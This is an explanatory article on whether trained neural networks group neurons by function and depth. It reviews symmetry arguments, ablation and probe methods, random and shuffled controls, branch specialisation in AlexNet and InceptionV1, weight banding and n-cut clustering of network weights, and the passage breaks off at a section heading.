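# How trained neural networks organise their weights by function and by depth

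## The claim and how it can be tested

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. It consists of many simple computing units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. During training, an algorithm finds the rules that lead from input to output by adjusting a very large number of values until the outputs are good enough. Studies of trained networks keep reporting two kinds of order: parts that serve the same function seem to belong together, and layers seem to run from simple features near the input to abstract ones near the output. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) notes that people have often assumed the learned values have no structure a person could understand.

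### Neurons, weights and training

A neuron multiplies each output from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to produce its activation. A weight is a learned number that sets how strongly one neuron's output affects another neuron. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Researchers can therefore study the weights without any data, but a study of activations describes the network only on the inputs they chose.

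In a dense layer, every neuron receives input from every neuron of the previous layer. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, in which small grids of weights slide across the image and produce maps of activations called channels. Researchers usually treat one channel as one neuron.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how wrong the outputs are, and the training algorithm computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In the usual version, stochastic gradient descent, each step uses only a small portion of the dataset, called a mini-batch (Sun and Guyon, 2023, *Modularity in Deep Learning*). This procedure doesn't directly reward groups or levels unless the designers add a term to the loss that does.

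### Two claims

One claim is that the weights or neurons that serve one function lie together, in some sense, and apart from those that serve another. The other is that the level of representation, meaning how far a layer's encoding is from the raw input, rises from layer to layer. Successive layers of an image network would encode edges, then textures, then objects. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give an edge detector and an ear detector as examples of features in image models, and the Golden Gate Bridge and the more abstract gender bias as examples of concepts.

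Organisation by function and organisation by depth need separate evidence, because a network could have either without the other. It might show a clear progression of levels while every function is spread over all the neurons of each layer. It might also split into two parallel halves, one per task, with no progression inside either half.

The grouping claim also needs a definition of "together", and the literature has no single agreed definition. Sun and Guyon found that the fields that use the word "modularity" do not universally agree on what it means, but share the idea that something is modular if it breaks down into sub-entities.

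### Why a neuron has no position

The obvious reading of "together" is spatial, as when a brain region sits at the back of the head. For an ordinary dense layer this reading fails. Take a network with a single hidden layer, that is, one layer between input and output, containing N neurons. Its output is

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

where w_j stands for the incoming weights of neuron j, b_j for its bias, a_j for its outgoing weights and σ for the activation function. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If neuron 3 and neuron 70 swap places and take their weights with them, the function stays exactly the same, as the short proof in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, credit the observation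 to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

A dense network with hidden layers of n₁, n₂, … neurons has at least n₁! × n₂! × … such rearrangements, according to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026). The dense networks that Filan and colleagues trained had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, so the number of rearrangements has more than 2,000 digits. All of these arrangements compute the same thing, so if a drawing shows one function on the left side of a layer, that position reflects only how somebody numbered the neurons.

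"Concentration" can mean that strong weights link certain neurons, that the same ability suffers when certain neurons stop working, or that a function is located in particular layers. Reordering the neurons within a layer doesn't change which layer they are in.

The grid inside a convolutional filter is an exception because it has a geometry, so permuting its elements gives a different convolution. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) points out that sparse wiring and linear residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, can also stop hidden neurons from being interchangeable. Designers can also give neurons positions on purpose. In *TopoLM* (2024), a language model with a brain-like layout, each neuron has a place on a two-dimensional sheet, and an extra loss term encourages neighbours to respond alike. *TopoNets* (2025) observes that most artificial networks lack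 any systematic organisation of their units, which fits with the need for such a term.

A related freedom affects the size of weights. With the common ReLU activation function, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten does not change the output. A large weight is therefore not necessarily important, and the results of any method that treats large weights as strong connections are somewhat arbitrary.

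### Structure and function

A cluster is a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest of the network. Researchers can find clusters from the weights alone. Functional specialisation is the degree to which a part of a network serves one task or kind of input and not others, and finding it requires testing what the part does. The word "module" is best kept for parts that have passed such a test, although many authors use it more loosely.

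One test is ablation, in which researchers disable neurons, weights or layers in a trained network and measure which abilities get worse. The most convincing result is a double dissociation, where removing one part harms task A but not task B, and removing another part harms B but not A. A null result is harder to interpret. Suppose two neurons each copy the input, and the output is on if either neuron is on. Removing one neuron doesn't change the output, even though both perform the function. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false findings in the field, gives this example and notes that large networks contain many such redundant pathways.

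A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the layer, but not whether the network uses it. Feature visualisation starts with a chosen neuron or group of neurons instead of a property. An algorithm alters an arbitrary image step by step until it strongly activates the neuron or group, and researchers then inspect the result for patterns such as edges, fur or wheels.

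Densely connected clusters of neurons do not necessarily specialise in different functions. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) describes a small network built from two densely connected halves of 25 neurons each. Each half saw its own handwritten digit. The correct answer depended on both digits, but in principle the halves needed to exchange only one bit, which was whether a digit was odd or even. The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that were present. A standard score of structural separation, Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), runs from 0 when the halves have all possible connections to 0.5 when they have none. Even above Q = 0.4, where at most about one in nine of the cross-connections remained, the halves specialised only weakly in their own digits. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional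 specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) reports an earlier version with 100 neurons per half, in which two of three measures of specialisation did not begin to rise until Q passed 0.49. The researchers imposed the structure of these toy networks by hand, so the results show that clusters without distinct functions are possible, but not how common they are in ordinary networks. Similarly, He and colleagues note that the complete wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* was not enough to describe how its nervous system produces its behaviour.

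The inference also fails in the other direction, because neurons can share a function without being directly connected. Fifty neurons in one layer of a simple layered network could all detect curves, though neurons in the same layer have no weights between them. Two functions can even be separable when no set of neurons is responsible for either. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves over time, on 11 cognitive tasks. When they compared two tasks that share no computational requirements, using tanh as the activation function, only 30% of neurons specialised in one of the two, and ablating the best candidates gave a double dissociation score of 0.00. Searching for a better grouping of neurons raised the score to 0.08. They then searched for groups of directions,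 each a weighted mixture of many neurons. Ablating those gave a score of 0.37, or 0.47 when the directions did not have to be at right angles.

So the two functions could be separated, but not by sorting whole neurons into groups. The evidence is solid for the recurrent networks, where the team intervened directly on held-out trials. The parallel finding for image and language models is weaker evidence about cause, because it is based on which inputs lie close together in each set of directions. The separation result still means that failing to find specialised neurons does not rule out the grouping claim, especially in networks that use superposition, which means storing more features than they have neurons.

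### Comparisons that guard against false order

Almost any large collection of numbers contains patterns if one looks hard enough. The *Dead Salmons* paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers used standard statistics on a dead salmon's brain scan and found apparent responses to human emotions. Studies of neural networks need a similar control, in which the pattern being tested for should be absent, and three such comparisons have become common.

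Comparing a trained network with an untrained one, which has the same architecture but random weights, can substantially change a conclusion. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, researchers trained probes on BERT, a language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with fresh random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model beat the copies. Much of the information was already available from the words themselves and remained after passing through random layers.

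Other methods have the same weakness. Béna and Goodman found that retraining the whole output stage of one half of their network gave excellent digit recognition even when that half's internal weights were random, so they had to pass the signal through only five neurons to make the measure meaningful. A mask, a set of on/off switches that keeps only the weights needed for a chosen task, can also find a working sub-network among random weights. Béna and Goodman used masks only after checking that they performed substantially better on trained networks than on random ones.

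Comparing trained networks with random ones can also support the depth claim. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split a layer's activations into many rarely active features. In many settings, scores of how well an automatic system could explain the features were similar for trained and random language models. However, the number of distinct words or word fragments that activated a feature tended to grow with depth in the trained models but not in the random ones. As the researchers say, this is an indirect sign of abstraction.

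The shuffled control is a copy of the trained network with the weights within each layer randomly rearranged. Shuffling keeps the values of the weights but, unlike reordering whole neurons, destroys the network's function. Training can leave a layer with a few large weights and many small ones, and any such uneven set forms some clusters by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore compared most of their networks with 50 shuffled copies, scoring each by its normalised cut, which measures how much connection strength runs between clusters. Comparing a trained network with shuffled copies can lead to a different conclusion from comparing it with an untrained network. In the study's dense networks before pruning (the removal of small weights), penalties on large weights improved clustering in absolute terms but worsened it relative to the shuffled copies.

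Ablating forty neurons usually does more damage than ablating four, whichever ones they are, and the damage also varies with the layer. Tests of a cluster's function therefore need random groups of neurons for comparison. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. More clusters than chance would predict were unusually important for accuracy, although in several networks the average cluster was no more important than a random group.

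### Where the order could come from

A pattern that survives these comparisons has three possible explanations. The first is that stacked layers and gradient descent produce order on nearly any problem. The second is that the order mirrors the data and the task, so that a problem made of two independent parts yields two groups of neurons. The third is that the order comes from the compute regime, which covers network size, capacity limits, penalties on weights and length of training. For instance, a network with few neurons may have no room to do the same work twice. These explanations imply different results when researchers change one factor and hold the rest fixed.

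| Explanation | Different data or task | Different size, limits or penalties | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning as such | Order remains, even when the data have no separable parts | Order remains | Order appears as the network learns, whatever it learns, and remains |
| Data and task | Order changes with the structure of the data | Order remains as long as the network can learn the task | Order stops changing once the network has learned the task |
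| Compute regime | Order remains if the constraints do | Order strengthens, weakens or disappears | Order may appear or fade even after accuracy has levelled off |

These are pure cases, and real networks need not follow any of them. In Béna and Goodman's later experiments, the two halves did not specialise when their digits were strongly correlated, since each digit then carried much information about the other. Specialisation in that set-up required separable data, and it was strongest with few neurons or few connections between the halves. The number of cross-connections was the main factor when each half had its own input. When both halves received both digits, the main factor was the number of neurons, and specialisation appeared around the point where one half had become too small to recognise both digits alone.

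Design choices also affect how much neurons specialise. Saha and colleagues trained a second set of recurrent networks on the same tasks with softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, in place of tanh, and the share of specialised neurons rose from 30% to 74%. Neither the tasks nor the length of training explains that gap. So "deep learning as such" is probably too coarse a label, and a claim about it has to name the kinds of network it covers. Combined causes are also easy to miss in an experiment that varies only one of them. For example, a change of data might have no visible effect in a network with spare capacity but a large effect in a small one.

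## Reading the weights of image networks directly

Neurons in an ordinary layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes. Dividing the layer into branches limits this freedom. A branch is a set of neurons, often spanning several layers, that exchanges no information with parallel branches until their outputs join. Moving a neuron to another branch changes which neurons it can reach, so it is meaningful which neurons end up in the same branch, and researchers can see this by inspecting the network.

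### AlexNet's two halves

The best-known example comes from the image classifier now called AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The network was too large for one graphics processor (GPU) with 3 GB of memory, so they put half of each layer's neurons on each of two GPUs and let the GPUs exchange activations only at certain layers. The first layer had 96 filters, 48 per GPU, and both halves received the full colour image. Neurons in the second layer took input only from first-layer neurons on their own GPU, while neurons in the third layer took input from second-layer neurons on both GPUs.

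After training, the filters on one GPU were largely insensitive to colour, while those on the other were largely colour-specific. The loss function did not reward this division. Krizhevsky and colleagues saw it in every run, whatever the random starting weights, although the two GPUs could swap roles. This swap is another example of the reordering symmetry, applied to halves of the network instead of single neurons.

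First-layer filters are a rare case in which the weights alone show what a neuron detects. Each weight multiplies the red, green or blue value of a pixel, so researchers can display the filter as a small colour picture. In later layers, the weights multiply the activations of other neurons, and researchers usually need feature visualisation to tell what a neuron responds to. Most claims about later branches are therefore about their neurons, even though the wiring defines which neurons belong to each branch.

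### Colour and curve detectors in InceptionV1

Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, looked for the same effect deeper in a network. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with nine blocks of four parallel branches. The branches in a block differ in size and filter size, and the one with 5×5 filters is the smallest. In the layer mixed3a, the researchers found nine neurons that distinguish black-and-white from coloured patches, all in the 5×5 branch. In the next layer, mixed3b, the 5×5 branch contained all 30 neurons with curve-related features, a family that includes circles, spirals and S-shapes. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, count only ten neurons in that layer as curve detectors in the strict sense.

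To find the probability of such a result by chance, imagine dealing the detectors into the layer's positions at random. The first black-and-white-versus-colour detector lands in the branch with probability 32/256. If it does, 31 branch positions remain among 255, so the second lands there with probability 31/255, and so on:

P = 32/256 × 31/255 × … × 24/248 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

For the curve family the product has 30 factors:

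P = 96/480 × 95/479 × … × 67/451 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻²³

| | Black-and-white versus colour (mixed3a) | Curve-related (mixed3b) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the layer | 256 | 480 |
| Neurons in the 5×5 branch | 32 | 96 |
| Detectors of this family | 9 | 30 |
| Expected in the branch by chance | about 1 | 6 |
| Found in the branch | 9 | 30 |
| Probability that all land there | 1 in 400 million | 1 in 6 × 10²² |
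| Upper bound given by Voss and colleagues | 1 in 10⁸ | 1 in 10²⁰ |

Both published bounds are correct. The researchers chose the families and branches after looking at the network, which makes striking coincidences easier to find, but this can't explain the result. Even with a million combinations of family and branch to choose from, the expected number of coincidences as unlikely as the colour result would be only 0.0025.

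The calculation assumes that each detector lands in a branch independently of the others, but related detectors use similar inputs and may well form together. If all 30 curve-related neurons formed as a group, the chance of the group ending up in this particular branch would be about one in five, not one in 10²². The tiny probabilities show that similar neurons gather in one branch, but they are no evidence that curves belong in the 5×5 branch. Establishing that would require retraining InceptionV1.

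Filter size is a rival explanation. The 5×5 filters cover more of the image than the 3×3 and 1×1 filters in the neighbouring branches, and a curve detector plausibly benefits from a wider view. Voss and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent layers with fairly similar features at the same scale. If filter size alone determined where features formed, the 5×5 branch of mixed3a should also contain curve detectors, and that of mixed3b should also contain colour detectors, but neither does. This is good evidence that filter size is not the only cause, though the features in a layer that benefit from a wider view may still be more likely to form in the branch with larger filters. AlexNet's two halves had filters of equal size, so filter size cannot explain their division.

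These are also the clearest cases the team found. They reported that the 5×5 branch of the following layer, mixed4a, leaned towards complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but they had not fully classified the neurons and so could not count them. In AlexNet's later layers, they saw dozens of small groups assigned to one side or the other but could not be confident that these were more than noise. Specialisation was clearest where a branch made up a small fraction of its layer. Hand-picked examples like these show that strong grouping can arise in a network trained in the ordinary way, but not what share of branches specialise. Any count based on hand-made families also depends on where the researchers drew the boundaries.

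### Features spread across branches

The counts treat each neuron as having one function, which superposition makes doubtful. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) at first assumed that features stay within branches and trained separate sparse autoencoders on single branches. A later analysis, with an autoencoder covering all of mixed3b, contradicted this assumption. Each feature could now combine neurons from any branch, and Gorton measured how much of its weighting was in the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated feature had about 80% of its weighting there, some had almost none, and many were probably spread over several branches. Curve detectors were still disproportionately common among the features concentrated in the 5×5 branch, so both methods show the grouping of curves, but the later analysis supports a strong tendency rather than "all 30".

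*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended this to the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. The method keeps only the 32 most active features for each position in an image. Examples from mixed4a agreed with the earlier guess about geometric shapes. In the 5×5 branches of the later layers, most examples concerned animals, starting with animals facing left or right, then more general animal features, and then features specific to dog breeds.

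The evidence is mixed on whether filter size affects which features a branch learns. Colour features in mixed4d were concentrated in a 1×1 branch, whereas the colour detectors of mixed3a were in a 5×5 branch, so colour has no fixed filter size. However, Bozoukov reports that similar features tend to recur in branches with the same filter size across layers, as one would expect if size mattered.

Some of the concentration is also modest. Bozoukov describes one animal feature as specialised because about 40% of its norm, or length, came from neurons in the 5×5 branch. That branch has an eighth of the layer's neurons, so if this is ordinary vector length, a feature spread evenly over the layer would already have 35% of its length there (lengths combine as squares, and the square root of 1/8 is 0.35). The same calculation for Gorton's branch, which has a fifth of the neurons, gives 45%, well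 below the 80% of the most concentrated feature. Without a comparison with random mixtures, Bozoukov's examples are only suggestive.

### Structure in layers without branches

Voss and colleagues suspected that branches merely expose a division that would exist anyway. Unbranched networks also learn edge filters and colour filters in their first layer. If the colour neurons connect mainly to one set of second-layer neurons and the edge neurons to another, training could put each set in its own branch at little cost. To look for such sets, the researchers examined the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, where there are no branches. They used singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a table of numbers into simple patterns:

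1. Arrange the weights in a matrix W, with one row for each first-layer neuron and one column for each second-layer neuron. The second layer has 1×1 filters, so each pair of neurons has a single weight.
2. Replace every weight by its absolute value. A strong inhibitory connection now counts the same as a strong excitatory one.
3. Decompose the result as |W| = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …. In each term, u contains a score for every first-layer neuron, v contains a score for every second-layer neuron, and σ is the strength of the pattern. The strongest pattern comes first.
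4. Plot each neuron by its scores in the first two patterns. Neurons that lie close together tend to connect to the same neurons in the other layer.

In the plots, the first pattern separated colour from black-and-white neurons in both layers. The second appeared to follow frequency, meaning the fineness of the stripes or spots a neuron detects. This suggested that a first layer with more than two branches would also divide by frequency, so the researchers trained a small network with four. One branch learned high-frequency black-and-white filters, another medium-frequency and mostly black-and-white ones, a third medium-frequency colour and the last low-frequency colour. The researchers had used unbranched weights to predict how a branched network would divide, and the match is the best evidence for their interpretation, although they showed only one such network.

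The decomposition is harder to interpret than it looks in the plots. In an invented example, each layer has two colour neurons and two edge neurons, and weights have absolute value 0.9 between neurons of the same kind and 0.1 between neurons of different kinds. The first pattern gives all neurons equal scores and contributes 0.5 to every entry. The second adds 0.4 within each kind and subtracts 0.4 between kinds. The division into groups appears in the second pattern because absolute values are never negative and the first pattern mostly reflects how strong each neuron's weights are overall.

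Voss and colleagues found the colour division in the first pattern. This fits the two-group reading if they first subtracted the averages, as principal component analysis does. The article's credits list the method as "weight PCA", which suggests they did. Otherwise, the result could partly reflect colour neurons having larger or smaller weights, and the size of weights in ReLU networks is somewhat arbitrary. Any matrix also has a leading pattern, and neurons that vary smoothly from colourful to grey would produce a plot similar to that of two separate groups. Testing for a real gap requires the clustering methods that Filan and colleagues applied to whole networks.

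*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) studies simple layered networks and counts a neuron as specialised if its weights align with directions that belong to one known group of inputs. A substantial fraction of the active neurons met this criterion. In two experiments, the researchers kept only the specialised neurons, froze their incoming weights and retrained the output stage, which largely restored the full network's accuracy. This method gives stronger evidence of what weights do than plotting them, but it requires knowing the relevant input groups in advance, and nobody has a complete list of these for photographs.

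### What retraining and a second dataset can show

The division in AlexNet's first layer is the most replicated finding in this line of work. Voss and colleagues found it again when they retrained AlexNet, when they trained other architectures with the first few layers split in two, and when they replaced ImageNet with Places, a dataset of photographed scenes. The singular value analysis also gave colour first and frequency second for a version of InceptionV1 trained on Places.

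The division appears in repeated training runs, so it is very unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights. It also appears when the network is trained to label scenes, so ImageNet's particular categories, such as its many dog breeds, can't explain it. But both datasets consist of ordinary colour photographs, with the same kinds of edges, shading and smoothly coloured surfaces. The comparison therefore can't show whether the division reflects how colour and brightness vary in photographs or whether gradient descent would produce it on nearly any data. Testing this would require training the same two-branch network on images in which colour and brightness vary differently than they do in ordinary photographs.

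A related experiment did alter the colours, though it did not involve branches. In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) measured which hues excite and inhibit the neurons of small image networks. When they trained networks on images with distorted colours, the preferred hues followed the statistics of the images. The distribution of neuron types stayed nearly identical when they encoded normal images in a different colour space. They concluded that the preferred hues come from the data and not from how the images encode colour. Photographs probably also shape AlexNet's colour half, but nobody has shown that the split itself requires them.

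### Identical branches and toy tasks

Voss and colleagues propose that a feedback loop sorts neurons by branch. The early part of a branch learns features that are useful to its later part, and the later part comes to rely on those features, so a small initial difference between branches grows. They offer this as an intuition and do not test it.

In *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, Brokman and Gilboa (2022) removed the filter-size problem by giving all branches the same architecture and adding up their outputs. The branches differed only in their random starting weights. They trained 16 such branches on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Some branches became important for particular classes, and others came to produce almost no output. Two branches helped recognise horses, deer and large birds, but one was most confident about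 close-ups of heads and the other about whole bodies.

They explain this through the gradient, which for any weight in a branch is the product of the whole network's error on an example and that weight's effect on its own branch's output. Once the branches together give the right answer, the error is close to zero and the example no longer changes any branch. So if one branch learns an example first, the others have little reason to learn it. In one toy problem, the number of active branches stayed almost constant as the researchers added more branches, so the extra capacity produced idle branches rather than a finer division of labour.

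*What Matters in Branch Specialization?* (2021) used an even more controlled task. The inputs were images of Gabor filters, which are striped patches at various angles, sizes and colours. In the first experiment, a network with one convolutional and one dense branch had to predict each patch's angle and average colour. The researchers then silenced each branch in turn. With only the convolutional branch working, the average error on angle was 0.0074, the same as for the intact network. With only the dense branch working, it was 0.3367, the same as with both branches silenced. Colour showed the reverse. This double dissociation appeared in all ten runs, and changing the tasks' relative weights in the loss did not alter it. A branch's architecture can therefore determine which function it acquires.

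The evidence from identical branches was less clear. The researchers trained two convolutional branches to judge angle and size, and called the branch that mattered more for size "conv 1". They state that the tasks went to different branches, but conv 1 was also better at judging angle, with an average error of 0.0498 on its own, compared with 0.2724 for the other branch alone. Taken at face value, these figures show one branch doing most of both tasks, which resembles Brokman and Gilboa's silent branches more than a division of labour.

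The training schedule also affected specialisation. Only one branch contributed to performance on angle when the researchers switched between the two tasks after every pass through the data, but both contributed when they switched every ten passes. The slower schedule also produced much worse networks, with an average error on angle of 0.0835 instead of 0.0065 before any silencing, so the weaker specialisation may partly reflect incomplete learning.

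### Weight banding

Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) reported in *Weight Banding* that the filters in the last convolutional layer of many image networks have horizontal stripes. To make the stripes visible, they took all the weights entering a neuron and used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce the input channels to three, which they displayed as red, green and blue. The resulting pictures vary from neuron to neuron in most layers, but in the last convolutional layer they look alike, with weights that change from top to bottom and hardly at all from left to right.

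The networks with bands had a pooling step near the end, typically global average pooling, which replaces each channel's map of activations with its average. AlexNet has no global average pooling and no bands. *Network In Network* (2013), which proposed global average pooling as a substitute for dense layers, describes the loss of spatial information as an advantage because the output changes less when an object moves. Petrov and colleagues suggest that the bands preserve information about vertical position before pooling discards it.

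They tested this on a simplified network that reliably developed bands, changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Rotate all training images by 90 degrees | The bands turn vertical |
| Remove global average pooling | The bands disappear |
| Average each row but keep the rows separate | The bands leave the last layer but appear clearly in the layer before it |

Removing the pooling step also gave the final dense layer 49 times as many weights, because it now received all 7×7 positions separately, and made the network overfit, meaning that it fitted its training images too closely. The researchers then repeated the rotation and the removal of pooling in three standard architectures. Rotation had the expected effect in all three. Removing pooling eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19.

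Even with that exception, this is a clear case of an architectural choice changing the form of the trained weights, established by intervention rather than by comparing finished networks. Pooling largely determines whether the bands form. The difference between up and down in photographs determines their direction, since rotating the photographs rotates the bands. The bands do not support the claim that neurons group by function, because nearly all the neurons in the layer share them.

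Architecture can also determine where certain kinds of neuron appear. Harris and colleagues trained 2,490 networks in nine settings, many with a bottleneck, a layer with very few neurons. Almost all the neurons in a bottleneck became opponent for both colour and position, meaning that one colour or position excited them and another inhibited them. Neurons in the next layer became non-opponent. Neither untrained networks nor networks without a bottleneck showed this arrangement by depth.

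## Measuring clusters in the graph of all weights

Most layers have no branches, so the architecture does not show how their neurons might be grouped. Filan and colleagues looked for groups in the weights of whole networks, using a standard graph-clustering method.

### Turning a network into a graph

A graph consists of points and edges that join pairs of points. For dense networks, Filan and colleagues treated every neuron as a point, including the input pixels and the outputs, and joined neurons in adjacent layers by edges. The strength of an edge is the absolute value of the weight between the two neurons, so a weight of −0.8 counts as much as a weight of 0.8. Biases aren't part of the graph. For convolutional networks, each channel is a point, and the strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute values in the grid of weights that links two channels. The convolutional graphs leave out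 the input layer and the dense layers at the end.

The degree of a neuron is the total strength of its edges. To score a division of the graph into k clusters X₁, …, X_k, the researchers used the normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + W(X₂)/vol(X₂) + … + W(X_k)/vol(X_k)

Here W(X) is the total strength of the edges that leave cluster X, and vol(X), its volume, is the sum of its neurons' degrees. Each fraction is the share of a cluster's connection strength that leads outside it. The n-cut divided by k is the average of these shares, so a low n-cut means the clusters are well separated.

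The score depends on how the weights are arranged, as the two networks below show. Each has two inputs, two outputs, two weights of 0.9 and two of 0.1.

| | Strong weights in separate pairs | Strong weights on one input |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from input 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Weights from input 2 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| Best division into two | Input 1 with output 1, input 2 with output 2 | Input 2 alone, everything else together |
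| Strength of the edges between clusters | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Volumes of the clusters | 2.0 and 2.0 | 0.2 and 3.8 |
| n-cut | 0.2/2.0 + 0.2/2.0 = 0.20 | 0.2/0.2 + 0.2/3.8 ≈ 1.05 |

The best division cuts the same amount of connection strength in both networks. Their scores differ because the measure divides this amount by the volumes, which penalises a division that merely cuts off one weakly connected neuron. Four such weights have only six arrangements, and two of them give 0.20, so a third of shuffled copies would match the clustered network. The dense networks that Filan and colleagues trained had about 400,000 weights before pruning, which makes a chance match far less likely.

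Trying every division of a large network would take too long. The researchers used spectral clustering, which finds a good division without guaranteeing the best one:

1. Put the edge strengths in a matrix A and the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute the normalised Laplacian L = D⁻¹(D − A).
2. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of scores, one per neuron, that L only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is small, strongly connected neurons tend to have similar scores.
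3. Treat the k scores of each neuron as its coordinates, and group nearby neurons with k-means, a common clustering algorithm.
4. Compute the n-cut of the resulting clusters.

For the first network in the table, the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue gives all four neurons the same score. The next eigenvector gives +1 to input 1 and output 1, and −1 to input 2 and output 2, which matches the division in the table.

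### Results by type of network

The dense networks learned to classify small greyscale images, either of handwritten digits (MNIST) or of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Filan and colleagues trained five networks per condition and divided each into 12 clusters, first before pruning and again after removing 90% of the weights. Some networks had dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. Others had an L1 penalty, on the absolute size of the weights, or an L2 penalty, on their squares. The averages for MNIST were:

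| Training | Pruned | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 of their copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | No | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | No | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | No | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 |
| Standard | Yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | Yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | Yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
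| L2 penalty | Yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

Fashion-MNIST gave almost the same pattern. Without weight penalties, every dense network was more clustered than all its shuffled copies, so the arrangement of the weights is very unlikely to be an accident. But the effect is small. Untrained networks had n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4, so about 86% of an average cluster's connection strength led outside it. After training and pruning, this share was still 74%, or 70% with dropout. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

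In the L1 rows, the shuffled copies are much more clustered than the trained networks. This may be because an L1 penalty leaves a few strong weights among many that are close to zero. When shuffled, the strong weights form nearly separate fragments, whereas a working network has to link them into paths from input to output. Some of the L2 networks had an n-cut near zero because a few small groups of neurons were practically disconnected from the rest. The researchers retrained these networks until this no longer happened, so the L2 results also need some caution.

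Convolutional networks clustered less reliably. Among small networks with three convolutional layers, trained on the same two datasets, those with an L2 penalty were more clustered than all their shuffled copies before pruning. Few others were, and none were after pruning. The L2 penalty had the opposite effect in dense networks. Filan and colleagues also trained VGG networks, which are deeper, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The trained network was more clustered than all its copies in only 10 of 50 comparisons, nine of which involved both dropout and pruning. Without dropout, pruning or weight penalties, the average n-cut was 8.19, against 3.82 for the copies. Dense networks also clustered less reliably on photographs. In the 2020 version of the paper, which used four clusters and greyscale CIFAR-10 images, only one of ten pruned networks without dropout was more clustered than all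 320 of its copies, and five were less clustered than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten were more clustered than all their copies.

The researchers then tested six published ImageNet classifiers, one trained network per architecture. Each was more clustered than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, but only by about 1% to 7% of the n-cut. Inception-V3, a relative of the branched InceptionV1, had by far the lowest n-cut, at 2.91. Its shuffled copies averaged 2.94, so nearly all of its clustering comes from the architecture, which shuffling preserves.

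### Clusters that follow the layers

The number of clusters made little difference as long as it was four or more. With two clusters, none of 40 pruned dense networks beat its shuffled copies. This is probably because the two-way division separates early layers from late ones and has little to do with function, and shuffling within layers can't change the n-cut of such a division. The measured n-cuts fit this explanation. These networks have six layers of neurons, counting input and output, and five sets of weights between them. If all five sets had the same total strength, separating the first three layers from the last three would cut one set and leave two intact on each side, for an n-cut of 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4. The measured values were close to this, between 0.31 and 0.33.

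So the absolute n-cut of a whole network partly reflects its layered structure. Comparing it with the n-cuts of shuffled copies removes most of this effect, which makes the comparison more informative about grouping by function.

### What produces the clusters

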